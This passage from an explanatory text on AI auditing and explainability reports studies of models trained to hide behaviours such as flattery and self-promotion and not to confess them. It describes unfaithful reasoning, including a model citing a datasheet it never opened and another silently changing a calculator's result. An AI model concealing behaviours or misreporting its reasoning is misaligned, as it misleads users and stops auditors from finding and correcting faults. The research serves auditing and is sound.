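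*AuditBench* (2026) compares such tools on language models that have hidden behaviours, including flattery, self-promotion and encouraging users to bond with them emotionally, and that were trained not to confess them. The auditor was an AI agent that could always chat with the model and received one extra tool at a time. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model checked whether any was right.

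The agent succeeded most often with black-box tools that organised its questioning. White-box tools helped with models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents and then learned from examples not to confess. On these models, the agent succeeded 40.2% of the time by chatting alone and 46.9% on average with a white-box tool. White-box tools made almost no difference on models that had learned the behaviour from sample conversations.

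How the researchers trained a model affected agents' success more than access to its internals did. Averaged over all the tools, agents found the behaviour in 51.3% of investigations for the easiest kind of model and 22.2% for the hardest. Some of the behaviours also appeared in ordinary replies, where an auditor can find them by asking enough questions.

These success rates are probably generous, because an agent that lists ten possible faults passes the test if one is right, while a developer would still have to work out which one is real. The test also doesn't show how a human expert would do with the same tools. An expert might get more out of a white-box reading than the agent did, or might be misled by it, as the clinicians were by the biased predictions.

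### When a model's reasoning leaves out the cause

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is *faithful* if it describes what actually determined the answer. Unfaithful reasoning can give a false cause, as when the model at Infineon supported its figures with quotations from a datasheet it had never opened. It can also leave out a real cause, as when Claude Opus 4.8 replaced the calculator's 5 with a 6 and didn't mention it.

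An auditor can test whether a model's explanation omits something by changing one detail of the input. Suppose a medical model recommends a painkiller for one patient but not for another whose record is identical except for race. If the explanations in both cases mention only symptoms and dosage, they omit race, the detail that changed the recommendation.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify bias in clinical models that had been trained to be biased by race, gender or age. The agent could question the model, or use two of its turns to get a reading from a white-box tool. The agent found racial bias most easily and age bias, the kind in the Michigan pneumonia model, least easily.

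The agent tended to succeed more often with black-box tools when a model's written reasoning mentioned its bias more often (a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Auditors may therefore do well mainly on models whose reasoning reveals the bias. The agent didn't necessarily succeed by reading the reasoning, though, because a bias that appears often in the reasoning may also be stronger, and so easier to see in the model's answers. The correlation is still a reason for caution about a clean audit of a model whose reasoning never mentions anything suspicious.

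Faithfulness matters less to someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right. A reader can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself, even if the model made up the argument after answering. Conversely, the heatmaps of the biased pneumonia model seem to have been faithful but hardly helped. *Justified or Just Convincing?* similarly distinguishes explanations that help people predict what a model would do with a different input from explanations that help them judge a given answer.

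A specialist repairing a model needs a faithful account of its reasoning, because an invented cause would lead them to fix the wrong thing. Results about checking answers therefore don't carry over to repairing models. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, for example, the error was always somewhere in the written steps. If a model reaches a wrong answer for a reason it doesn't write down, even the best layout can only show steps that look sound.

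### Showing detail on request

Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, another chapter of its advice for people who build AI products, recommends *partial explanations*, which cover only what affects the user's trust and decisions. A plant-identification app might say that a plant is probably poison oak and name the features that suggest it. Most users don't want a heatmap or a page of reasoning with every answer, but curious users can open further detail, which designers call *progressive disclosure*.

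Some evidence supports this approach. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which layered explanations in a clinical setting reduced information overload while supporting appropriate reliance on the AI. In their own experiment, a layout that kept the text but showed one step at a time did better than plain text. But users of that layout could step through all the reasoning before giving a verdict, and they were told to look for errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would open hidden detail when nothing seems wrong.

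Google PAIR advises showing explanations in response to a user's action, particularly when the system does something unexpected. This works for a restaurant app that suddenly recommends only Italian food, but in a silent failure the user has no reason to click for an explanation. A wrong diagnosis, for example, may be just what the doctor expected. In the fact-checking experiment, participants said they used the explanations slightly less often when the AI was wrong (48.1% of the time) than when it was right (55.5%).

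Google PAIR's advice for high stakes and missing data suits silent failures better, because the system warns users without being asked. For example, a running app warns after 6 p.m. that its routes don't take street lighting into account, and a navigation app tells someone driving to the airport that its traffic data refreshes only once an hour. Both messages are undercutting defeaters in Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's sense. Unlike the heatmap of an 80-year-old's bones, they state the problem in words and tell the user what to check. They work only for limitations the designers already know about, and users may soon stop reading a warning that appears every evening.
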